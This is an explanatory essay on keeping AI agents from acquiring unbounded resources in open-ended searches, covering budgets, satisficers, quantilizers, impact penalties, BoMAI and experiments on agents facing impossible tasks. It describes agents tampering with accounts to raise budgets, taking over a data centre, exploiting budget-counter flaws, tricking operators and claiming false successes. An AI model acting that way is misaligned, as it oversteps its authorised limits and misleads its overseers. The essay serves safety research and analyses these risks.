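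Rewriting the pi goal as "settle whether a run exists" would improve it, but wouldn't limit what the agent acquires. A proof that pi is normal would then count as success too, although it wouldn't give the run's position. But the agent may be unable to find such a proof, and more computing power helps with looking for proofs as well as reading digits.

### A fixed amount of work

An agent told to "examine the first N digits and report the result" succeeds if its report is correct, whether or not it finds a run. The designer knows in advance roughly how much work this takes, and the agent gains nothing by reading past digit N.

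Arbital calls a goal a "task" if an AI can satisfy it completely while optimising only a limited region of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Find a run" has none of these limits. "Find a run by Friday" limits the time but not the effort. Reading the first N digits comes closest to a task, because it needs one computer and a known amount of time and electricity.

An expected-utility maximiser would still keep recalculating because it doubts its result, but charging it for each calculation solves most of this. Suppose N is 314 trillion, a correct report is worth $1 million, and each complete calculation costs the agent $430 in electricity. If its first result has a 1% chance of being wrong and each recalculation halves that chance, the agent recalculates four times and stops, having spent about $2,150 (ignoring the small expected cost of correcting an error). If the report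 were worth $1 billion, the agent would recalculate 14 times and spend about $6,500. Spending only triples when the reward grows a thousandfold, because a larger reward justifies more checks but not more digits.

Combining a fixed N with a price sets a much tighter limit than a price alone, because N limits the search and the price limits the checking. To deal with doubt, Arbital proposes changing how the agent chooses, so that it can accept any plan that is likely enough to succeed.

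Arbital adds that an AI whose main goal is a bounded task can still demand resources without limit. This can happen if the AI contains a process with its own open-ended goal, such as a routine that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible and has no natural stopping point.

### Budgets imposed from outside

All these rewrites change what the agent gains from its actions, whereas a budget imposed from outside leaves the goal unchanged and limits what the agent can use. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) formalizes this for AI agents that use tools to answer questions. The agent tries to give a correct answer within a fixed number of tool calls and tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model produces). A correct answer is worth the same however much of the budget the agent uses.

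An agent with a search goal therefore has an incentive to get its budget raised. Suppose it is looking for 15 sevens in a row in random digits, and its budget covers 314 trillion digits, which gives it a 24.6% chance of success. Doubling the budget would raise this to 43.2%. Suppose the agent could try to double its budget by tampering with the accounts, but would lose everything if the attempt failed. Tampering would still improve its chance of success as long as the chance of the tampering failing was below about 43%.

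An agent with a high enough price in its goal doesn't have this incentive. The agent in the first stopping example gives up after about 220 days and $220,000, so it would leave most of a $1 million budget unspent and gain nothing from another million. This suggests a simple way to test whether a limit is inside the goal, by offering the agent more than it asked for and seeing whether it uses the extra.

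Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that AI agents need more than the limits operating systems place on ordinary programs, which are set regardless of the program's goal. In Foster's view, an agent should reason about its budget, use more for valuable goals, and negotiate for more resources when it runs short. That is reasonable for a task such as booking a trip. In an open-ended search, however, the agent can always truthfully report that searching another trillion digits would improve its chances. It doesn't weigh that improvement against the resources required, so whoever approves the request has to.

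The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's written rules for its models, requires a model working on its own to have an agreed scope, which can include a deadline and a maximum cost. Every scope must include a timer, and when it runs out the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the model can't complete its task within the scope, it should notify the user and ask for approval to go further. It may not acquire resources or create sub-agents without explicit authorisation, and any sub-agents must keep to the same scope. Models also may not adopt accumulating computing power as a goal of their own. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

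In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose something similar that software can enforce. Their contract specifies the agent's inputs, outputs, skills, resource limits and duration, along with the criteria for success and the conditions that end the work. These conditions are separate from the success criteria, so an agent that runs out of budget or time has to stop even if it has found nothing. They describe a team that deployed four AI agents in late 2025. Two of them spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, which led to a $47,000 bill. All eight popular agent frameworks they surveyed offered iteration limits and timeouts, but this team had set no stopping conditions.

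Anthropic offers both advisory and enforced budgets. With an advisory budget, its model Claude sees a running count of the tokens it has left. Anthropic's *Task budgets* calls this a soft hint, which Claude may exceed if interrupting its current action would be disruptive. If the advisory budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the task, reduce it drastically or stop early with a partial result. The enforced budget is a separate setting that cuts off the output of any single request. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) uses a similar counter for tool calls, on the hypothesis that an agent that can see its remaining budget will adapt its strategy without further training. However, Ye and Tan cite work showing that language models often exceed tight token budgets.

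Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates an enforced spending cap on an agent with a nearly open-ended goal, which is to keep researching a market until it is confident that its brief is complete. With a cap of ten cents, the agent made 11 tool calls and stopped before it had written anything. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed, finished the brief and stopped at a total of $1.83. The cap only paused the agent, and the work ended because the agent judged that it had done enough. An agent looking for a thousand sevens would have spent the full $5 and continued if the cap were raised again.

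### Costs that nobody counts

An agent can overrun its budget without trying to get around it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, mostly from public reports by users of 21 software frameworks. The collection can't show how common overruns are, because Khan went looking for them, but it shows how they happen. Many tools add up the cost only after the agent has committed to it. Some providers also charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the limit on output doesn't cover.

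Sub-agents can also overspend a shared budget if several read the same balance at once, because each may see enough left for its own next step. In Khan's tests, the agents exceeded the budget in all 30 trials with a counter that lacked protection against this, and in none of 30 when only one agent at a time could update the balance. For a single agent, four lines of code worked as well as Khan's much more elaborate program.

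*Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating AI agents, avoids this by taking each agent's allowance out of the budget of the agent that gave it the work. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning one to another agent. The developers fixed this in the next version. The error was accidental, but it is the same kind of sign error as a price on net spending, and an agent that wanted a larger budget would have had good reason to exploit it.

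Other gaps come from when a budget counts and what it leaves out. Docker, a company that makes software for running programs in isolation, warns that restarting its agent server resets the budget counters, even if the agent resumes an old conversation. Its budget system also doesn't control work that the agent passes to certain outside programs. In Avilla's demonstration, the platform checks the cap between requests, so the agent spent 12 cents before the ten-cent cap stopped it. That overrun is minor, but the cap also counts only the cost of model tokens. It would not count the electricity used by someone else's server, so an agent could search for sevens there without using up its budget.

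### Targets just beyond the limit

Any limit will sometimes stop a search just before it would have succeeded. A search for Brouwer's block 0123456789 that examined only the first 17 billion digits of pi would have ended about 2% too soon. A search for a counterexample to Pólya's conjecture that stopped at 900 million would have missed the smallest one by less than 1%.

These near misses don't show that the limits were wrong. The next billion digits are no more promising than the last billion, so an agent that always went a little further would never have a reason to stop. The report "There is no run in the first N digits" is also correct even if a run begins at digit N + 1, and anyone who thinks the search is worthwhile can order a longer one.

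AI agents are not yet good at recognising when a budget will be too small. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. The researchers replayed each attempt and, after every step, asked the model how much more it would need or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it. In failed attempts, the models usually recognised the problem only in the last fifth of their total resource use.

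Lin and colleagues also calculated that if an agent had stopped as soon as it judged its task impossible, this would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed attempts and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on the value of success. However, the tasks were fairly short, and the attempts produced evidence about the models' progress, which a search for sevens does not.

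A person who doesn't know how far to search can order a series of fixed tasks, each twice as long as the one before. If the run of digits being sought ends at position n, the last search covers less than 2n digits and all the searches together cover less than 4n, even if the agent starts from scratch each time. If the first task covered a billion digits, the sixth would have found Brouwer's block. After each report, the person can decide whether a search twice as long is worthwhile, and the agent has nothing to gain from that decision as long as its goal covers only the current task.

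## Agents that do not maximise: satisficers, quantilizers and related designs

A designer can also keep the search goal and change the rule the agent uses to choose a plan. Suppose an agent has three plans for finding a run of sevens, and there is a 50% chance that the run is within anyone's reach. The last column of the table shows how often people would choose each plan if given the same job. The figures are made up for illustration.

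| Plan | Computer-hours | Chance of success | Share of people who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search overnight on a laptop | 8 | 10% | 99.9% |
| Rent a server | 1,000 | 40% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Take over a data centre | 1,000,000 | 49% | 1 in a million |

An expected-utility maximiser takes over the data centre, because that raises its chance of success by nine percentage points over the rented server.

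### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected value reaches a set threshold. In a search, the expected value is the chance of success, so a satisficer with a 95% threshold accepts any plan at least 95% likely to work. This removes most of the need to keep checking. An agent that is 99% sure its run of sevens is real has already passed the threshold and can stop.

However, Arbital points out that the rule permits mild plans without excluding extreme ones, since a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also clears a threshold of 95%. With a threshold of 35% in the example, the rented server and the data centre both qualify. The rule does not favour the server, so the choice depends on details of the program, such as the order in which it considers plans. The designer could tell the agent to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, but that requires a measure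 of resource use that covers everything the agent can affect.

Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer may also turn itself into a maximiser. Unless others penalise maximisers, a maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, so it would meet the threshold whenever the satisficer would. A self-improving agent might find it easier to rewrite itself as a maximiser than to work out a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have very carefully ruled out this self-modification.

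The argument shows that a satisficer may accept becoming a maximiser, not that it would want to. In some cases, though, becoming one is the only acceptable option. A commenter on Armstrong's post gives the example of Sally, a game show contestant whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she were a maximiser, she would take the 10 and so expect 9. Sally can therefore reach her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximiser, unless she can commit to a whole strategy before the toss, in which case she would still behave as a maximiser does.

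### When no plan reaches the threshold

None of the three plans in the table has even a 50% chance of success, because the run may not be there. A satisficer with a threshold of 95% therefore has no acceptable plan, and its fallback rule determines what it does.

If the fallback is to take the best plan available, the agent takes over the data centre, whereas if it is to do nothing, the agent turns down a plan that would use one night's electricity for a 10% chance of success. A compromise that accepts any plan with at least 95% of the best available chance still leads to the takeover, because only that plan clears the resulting threshold of 46.6%.

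The compromise does just as badly in the earlier example of a ten-year search for a thousand sevens. A maximiser spends the first 8.6 years building hardware and ends up with 377 times what it started with. An agent that accepts 95% of the best available chance still has to build for at least eight years, and ends up with at least 264 times its original hardware.

A satisficer can keep extending its search even when the target certainly exists. Suppose an agent is looking for ten sevens in a row in random digits and accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Its plan has to cover about 33.3 billion digits. If it reads 30 billion and finds nothing, the rest of the plan has only about a 26% chance of working. An agent that judges the plan afresh at that point must replace it with one that covers another 33.3 billion digits, and it will have to keep doing this until it finds a run.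 An agent that judges its plan only once, at the start, stops when the plan is finished, even if it has found nothing.

One might instead require that the expected utility never fall below the threshold. A reply under Armstrong's post points out that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its estimate. A searching agent would then refuse to look at any more digits.

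Satisficing works much better when the task has a fixed size. If the job is to read the first N digits and report correctly, one careful calculation may be 99% likely to succeed, so the agent has an acceptable plan from the start and no reason to improve on it.

More recently, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds to language models. Its method, SITAlign, steers a model's answers as the model produces them, maximising one objective while keeping the others above acceptable levels. In a search, the choice of which objective to maximise matters a great deal. An agent that maximises its chance of success within a limit on computer-hours will use its whole allowance. An agent that uses as few hours as possible while keeping a 35% chance of success will rent the server, but it again needs a fallback if 35% is out of reach.

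### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a more exact form of satisficing. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the baseline, and picks an action at random from that fraction.

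With q = 0.01, the quantilizer in the example keeps the best 1% of what people would do. This includes everyone who would take over the data centre and everyone who would rent a server, and the rest are people who would use a laptop. The quantilizer therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over the data centre and a 10% chance of renting the server, and otherwise uses the laptop. Its chance of success is 13%, compared with about 10% for a typical person.

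The guarantee follows from one inequality. Let D(a) be the baseline probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total baseline probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It keeps only part of a plan that straddles the cut-off, and it never chooses the plans below. So for every plan,

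Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of plan a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the baseline.

People in the example use about 10 computer-hours on average, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses at most 1,000 on average. It actually averages about 207, and nearly half of that comes from the small chance of taking over the data centre. It would average the full 1,000 if 1% of people used 1,000 hours, everyone else used none, and the 1% had the best chance of success.

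The quantilizer's bound limits the average harm across searches, not the harm from any single search, so one search in 10,000 still ends in a takeover. But it applies to every kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought to measure. A penalty on resource use limits only the resources it covers, while the quantilizer's bound also applies to harm to the data centre's owners.

The same inequality also limits the chance of success, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 100 times as likely as the baseline to find the run. Arbital describes this as a drawback, since some good outcomes may be very unlikely given how things normally go.

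According to MIRI, quantilization is the best strategy among those that keep costs low in this sense. In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey explains that if an agent chooses some plan far more often than people do, that plan might have an unnoticed cost. If the agent limits how much more often than people it chooses any plan, it gets the most utility by choosing the best plans as often as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

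The design also offers some protection against the agent building a maximiser. If one person in ten million would respond to the job by writing one, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 100,000 times, whereas a satisficer's chance of doing so has no such limit.

### Hopeless searches

A quantilizer can behave exactly like its baseline when every plan is equally hopeless. If the agent knows that no run exists, every plan has zero chance of success, so all plans tie at the cut-off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* defines the quantilizer to divide probability among tied plans in proportion to the baseline, so Q(a) equals D(a) for every plan. The agent then uses about 10 hours on average, not 1,000. This seems right, because departing from the baseline could do harm and couldn't help.

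The result depends on how the designer handles ties. The formal definition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) allows tied plans to be ranked in any order, so the best 1% could consist of the plans that use the most resources, even though they are no better than the others.

It also depends on the plans being exactly equal. In a search for a thousand sevens, a plan that reads 125,000 times as many digits is 125,000 times as likely to succeed, although both chances are practically zero. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of plans, so it favours those that read more digits just as strongly as it would in a search with a good chance of success. The designer could fix this by having the agent treat any chance below, say, one in a billion as zero, as long as it applies the rule to the search as a whole.

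### Where the baseline comes from

*Explained simply quantilizers* uses the digits of pi to show why human behaviour is an attractive baseline. A person who has a year to calculate as many digits as possible will do reasonable things, while an optimising AI might take over another supercomputer. However, the guarantee depends on how the people in the baseline behave. Suppose 5% of analysts would adjust their analysis until it gave a significant result, and this is the surest way to meet the goal of finding a pattern. Then the best 1% of plans are all of this kind, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes false discoveries far more often than the average analyst.

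Taylor (2016), in *Another view of quantilizers*, describes a quantilizer as treating its utility function as an estimate that tends to be accurate on average across the baseline. Such an estimate can still be badly wrong about a few rare plans, so the agent shouldn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

A language model trained on human writing could supply the baseline. The agent could generate 100 plans and carry out the one that looks best. Because the chosen plan must be one of the 100, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the baseline, which is the same bound as for q = 0.01. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that this is worth much, because choosing from a model's best outputs adds little capability compared with using a bigger model and considerably weakens the safety guarantee. If the designer instead asks the model to imitate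 unusually capable people, the agent loses its guarantee relative to normal human behaviour.

The guarantee can also fail when the agent makes many choices in a row. Suppose taking over the data centre requires three unusual steps, and only 1% of people would go ahead at each one. Then one person in a million would complete the takeover, as in the table. A quantilizer that picks a whole plan at once would complete it at most once in 10,000 times. But if it quantilizes each step separately and the unusual step always ranks highest, the top 1% it chooses from contains only that step, so it always completes the takeover. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

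Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proposed a quantilizer for sequences of decisions. In the simplest version, the agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks at random among the states where it saw a high enough reward, and stays there. They proved that the agent loses little reward on average if few states give false rewards. An agent searching the digits of pi would never finish the first stage, because there is always another stretch of digits to visit.

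### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a reward that didn't match what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being as far to the right as possible. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey used recordings of people's attempts as the baseline.

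The agents that maximised the reward did badly at the real task in all three environments, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The pinball result fits the theory poorly, because pinball was the only task where the mathematical guarantee applied. The guarantee holds only if hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. Carey proved that if they can be both, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

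None of these agents could acquire hardware, so the tests don't show how a quantilizer would behave in an open-ended search. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument for expecting power-seeking to agents that don't maximise, including quantilizers whose baseline gives every option the same weight. Under such a baseline, a takeover is no more unusual than an overnight search, which removes most of the protection that quantilizing would otherwise give.

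*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a principled limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. Training never captures a developer's intentions perfectly, and beyond some point further optimisation can make the results worse by the developer's own standard. Nobody can locate that point in advance, which is a good reason to limit optimisation with a parameter like q, but also means that nobody knows how small q can safely be.

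### Agents that aim for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that try to bring expected results into a set range, called an aspiration. In one example, the goal is to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each, and buying eleven is as much a failure as buying nine.

Before it acts, the agent works out which expected results it can achieve. In the search example, its chance of success can be anywhere from 0, if it does nothing, to 49%. An aspiration of 95% is outside this range, so the designer can learn that it is unreachable before the search begins. The designer shouldn't simply replace it with 49%, the nearest feasible value, because the agent can reach that only with the data centre.

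The agent also adjusts its aspiration as it goes, which solves the problem of the satisficer that keeps extending its search. Suppose it aims for exactly a 95% chance of finding a run of ten sevens in random digits. After 30 billion digits without success, it aims for only a 26% chance from the rest of the search, rather than a fresh 95%, because most of the original 95% came from outcomes in which it would already have found a run. The next 3.3 billion digits provide that 26% chance. Once the agent has read them, its remaining aspiration is zero and it stops, whether or not it has found a run.

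Dima and colleagues proved that their algorithm meets any feasible aspiration if the agent has a correct model of its environment and the task has a finite number of steps. But the guarantee covers only averages. An agent that aims for a 25% chance of success could choose between the laptop and the server by tossing a coin. It could also take over the data centre 38% of the time and otherwise use the laptop. Adding a second aspiration, to use at most 1,000 computer-hours on average, rules out the second plan, but the agent could still take over the data centre about once in 2,000 searches.

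Many plans usually satisfy an aspiration, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a default way of acting, such as one learned from people, and avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against minimising any of these measures outright, since that would bring back the dangers of optimisation. They prefer a random choice weighted towards safer actions.

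In numerical experiments, they measured how quickly one part of the algorithm runs in small, randomly generated environments. They also report encouraging early results for a version that learns from experience, with a single quantity to control. They did not test whether the agent leaves other people's hardware alone.

### Penalties for gaining power

Another approach keeps the maximiser but subtracts a penalty for side effects or for gaining power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, develops one called attainable utility preservation. The designer picks a set of other goals that the agent isn't pursuing, such as winning at chess or calculating digits of e. The agent then scores each action by

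reward − λ × average change in how well it could achieve the other goals,

where it measures the change against doing nothing and counts gains and losses alike. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing power is useful for most goals, so an agent that acquires a lot of it pays a large penalty even if the designer never mentioned computers.

Suppose the laptop search leaves the agent's other abilities unchanged, renting the server changes them by 0.02 on average, and taking over the data centre changes them by 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the laptop scores 0.10, the server 0.39 and the data centre 0.24, so the agent rents the server. If λ is below about 0.19, it takes over the data centre.

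The penalty works especially well when the search is almost hopeless. If a data centre would raise the chance of finding a thousand sevens by 1 in 10^880, any sensible penalty outweighs the gain. The penalised agent compares the gain with the resources it would have to take, whereas a quantilizer ignores how small the gain is. The penalised agent may still search forever on its laptop if doing so carries no penalty, but it has no reason to acquire a second laptop.

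An agent might get around the penalty by leaving its own abilities unchanged and building a separate program to take over the data centre. Arbital raises the more general concern that agents trying to minimise their impact still optimise as hard as they can, so they can exploit any small flaw in the impact measure. It therefore recommends combining a penalty with milder optimisation and a small, achievable goal.

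Turner found that the method made agents act cautiously and keep their options open, both in small grid worlds and in more complex environments derived from Conway's Game of Life. These agents could damage their surroundings but could not buy or steal computers.

### An agent with no use for the outside world

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed BoMAI, an agent that has nothing to gain from power over the outside world. BoMAI works in episodes with a time limit. It exchanges text with a human operator, who gives it rewards, and it tries to maximise only the rewards in the current episode. The theorem assumes that nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the episode is over. By then its rewards are settled, so gaining outside resources, such as a data centre, could not increase them.

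A deadline alone would let the agent take over hardware before time ran out. Isolation prevents this, and BoMAI doesn't prepare for later episodes because it focuses on a single one. In a search for a run of sevens, it would use the computer it already has until it found one or the episode ended.

However, BoMAI has to learn a model of how the world works, and in that model its reward might be whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than what the operator decided. Both versions could fit everything BoMAI has observed so far. With the wrong one, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into having someone alter that memory after the episode.

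To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by β, which is between 0 and 1. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which the outside world affects the current rewards needs more memory than the true one. They also assume that BoMAI gives the true model some initial weight, and that nobody has tampered with its computer.

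Under these assumptions, they proved that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. They also proved that in the long run it earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less. Neither result shows how long this takes, so BoMAI may still be ambitious early on.

Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence on the assumption about memory by comparing successful agents in ten simulated environments, using the width of each agent's neural network as a rough measure of its memory. Larger environments tended to need wider networks, from 8 to 24 units in the three smallest to 1,600 in one of the largest. Cohen and colleagues call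 this evidence preliminary, and it concerns the size of environments in general, not the specific models that BoMAI would have to reject.

Even if all the assumptions hold, BoMAI tries to earn reward rather than to be right. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise mistakes. An operator who can check a reported run of sevens is at little risk of being misled, but a false proof that no run exists might be much harder to spot.

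## What current AI agents do when a task cannot be completed

Most AI agents in use today are language models that can call software tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. Their developers trained them to complete tasks and did not build them as quantilizers or anything like BoMAI. Theory therefore gives little idea of what they will do when a task is impossible, and researchers have had to find out by experiment.

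An agent with an impossible task can respond in four ways that matter for an open-ended search:

- It keeps working and spending.
- It stops and admits that it has not succeeded.
- It claims a success it has not had, or fakes one.
- It tries to get more resources.

An agent may do several of these in one attempt. Most of the experiments concern spending, admissions and false claims, and there is much less evidence about attempts to get more resources.

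In several of the experiments, the researchers knew that the task was impossible, and a careful agent could have worked this out. A search for a run of a thousand sevens in pi is different, because neither the agent nor anyone checking its work knows whether the run exists. An agent that lacks a tool it needs should stop at once, but the right time to stop a search like this depends on the odds of success, the reward, and the resources that further searching would use. Recognising an impossible task from clear evidence is easier than deciding when to stop such a search, so an agent that fails at the first is unlikely to do well at the second.

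### Tasks with a missing tool

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made possible tasks impossible by removing the tools they required. An agent asked to make a payment, for example, would have no payment tool. To decide which tools to remove, they had three AI models attempt 2,327 tasks from four existing collections and noted which tools appeared in every successful attempt. This gave them 1,036 tasks. Two people experienced with such agents checked 283 of these and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

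Nine models then tried the tasks, with instructions to judge first whether each task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if the tools it needed were missing. GPT-5.5 did best but still carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, carried on with 73.9%. In simulated customer service for shops and airlines, where one step often depends on another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 99.1%.

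When a model carried on, it used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as when it stopped. GPT-5.5, for example, used about 6,000 tokens instead of 1,300. Part of this gap may come from the tasks, since a missing tool is probably harder to notice in a long task than in a short one. The experiment shows that agents often fail to stop, but 6,000 tokens is very little work for a current model, so it doesn't show how long they would persist in a task with no natural end.

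Having one model write a plan and another execute it helped more than using a stronger model. The best pair continued with only 2.6% of the impossible tasks, while its planner, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, had continued with 57.8% when working alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the planner has to list what a task requires before either model calls a tool, which exposes gaps that a single agent finds only halfway through. Larger models weren't always better. In the Llama 3.1 family, the largest version continued more often than the next largest because it tended to keep trying alternatives.

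Some models appeared to complete impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the model had given an answer without calling any of the required tools. It may have remembered the answer, since the original tasks were public. It isn't clear how common these apparent successes were, because their published counts are identical to the counts of all runs in which a model carried on, including runs that the token comparison treats as failures.

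### Plans that cannot exist

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 planning problems, ten of which had no solution. In one, the agent had to deliver packages in a city whose only truck was missing. Another required a tower in which every block rested on another block, forming a circle. Each problem has a finite number of possible situations, so a computer can check them all and prove when no plan works. A search through the digits of pi can't be checked this way because the digits never end.

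The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, using several prompting methods. Some methods required a complete plan and others had the model act one step at a time, but all of them let the model declare the problem unsolvable. The models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable problems (about 9%). More than a third of these came from a single problem, in which a robot had to pick up balls but had no working gripper. The models called a solvable problem unsolvable just once in 1,440 attempts.

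These are old models, deliberately chosen because they weren't trained in long reasoning, so the 9% is no guide to current agents. The more interesting result is that they almost always proposed a plan that didn't work instead of reporting that there was none. Agents that used a second copy of the model to criticise each step recognised none of the unsolvable problems.

The experiment can't show how long the agents would have persisted, because an illegal action, such as moving a block with another on top of it, ended the attempt. About nine in ten of the step-by-step agents that failed to recognize an unsolvable problem were stopped this way.

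### Training a model to give up

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real search, because the models couldn't prove that their task was hopeless. The models had to solve Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The puzzles have solutions, but the larger ones are often too hard for the models. A model that fails can therefore honestly say that it couldn't find an answer, but not that none exists.

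The models almost never gave up when their instructions didn't mention it. On the hardest puzzles, telling them that they could admit defeat prevented less than a fifth of the futile attempts. Most failures looked like solutions but contained a mistake. One model that needed to reach 275 offered an expression equal to 280 and wrote that it equaled 275. In another 30–40% of failures, the model kept proposing new combinations until it ran out of space. For Qwen3-32B, attempts that ended in an overconfident answer were two to three times as long as those that ended in a refusal.

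Standard training helps explain this. It rewards a correct answer and counts anything else as a failure, so a model loses nothing by guessing. The agent that looks for sevens has the same incentive to guess.

Guan and colleagues changed the reward to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of failure and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns an average reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. That is more than 0 only if p is above one half, so the model earns more on average by admitting failure when its answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

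The new reward didn't work by itself for Qwen3-8B, because the model rarely gave up and so had little chance to learn that giving up was better than being wrong. The full method, called CaRL, also takes the model's failed attempts, replaces each wrong answer with an admission of failure and a summary of what the model tried, and trains the model on these edited attempts. The table compares CaRL with other kinds of training. Its "wrong answers" columns give the share of failures in which the model offered a wrong answer instead of admitting failure. Training used only Countdown puzzles, so the Sudoku results show whether the models could apply what they learned to a new kind of puzzle.

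| Training of Qwen3-8B | Countdown solved | Wrong answers among failures | Sudoku solved | Wrong answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.7% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 89.4% |
| Standard reward | 64.1% | 99.0% | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| New reward only | 62.7% | 99.0% | 44.6% | 86.0% |
| Imitating correct answers and admissions | 59.1% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| CaRL | 61.0% | 7.0% | 46.3% | 43.0% |

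Standard training made the model solve slightly more Countdown puzzles, but it almost stopped admitting when it could not solve one. CaRL greatly reduced wrong answers without making the model worse at either puzzle, although the model still gave a wrong answer in 43% of its Sudoku failures. The model that learned by imitation gave up on 95% of the Sudokus and solved none, which shows how easily a model can learn to give up on almost everything. With the larger Qwen3-14B, CaRL reduced the share of wrong answers to 1% on Countdown and 36% on Sudoku, but the share of Sudokus solved also fell by about six percentage points.

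The new reward puts a price on being wrong but not on searching, although in practice CaRL made the responses shorter.

The trained model gave a good admission of failure when it was asked to make 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. It reported that it couldn't solve the problem and described what it had tried. It would have been wrong to say that the target was out of reach, because 65 + 90 + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) is a solution. Similarly, an agent that has read a trillion digits of pi without finding its run should report that it failed and describe its search, without claiming that the run doesn't exist. Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed in the summer of 2026, a few months before the proof, which shows that a goal can be achievable even when an agent fails to reach it.

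### Stopping and saying so

An agent may also stop without telling anyone that something is wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task is the same except for one change that gives the agent a reason not to act, such as a missing tool, contradictory instructions or a tool that fails halfway through. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses at random can't expect more than 25%.

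Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Models that completed the possible version of a task were no more likely to hold back on the changed version and, if anything, were slightly less likely to.

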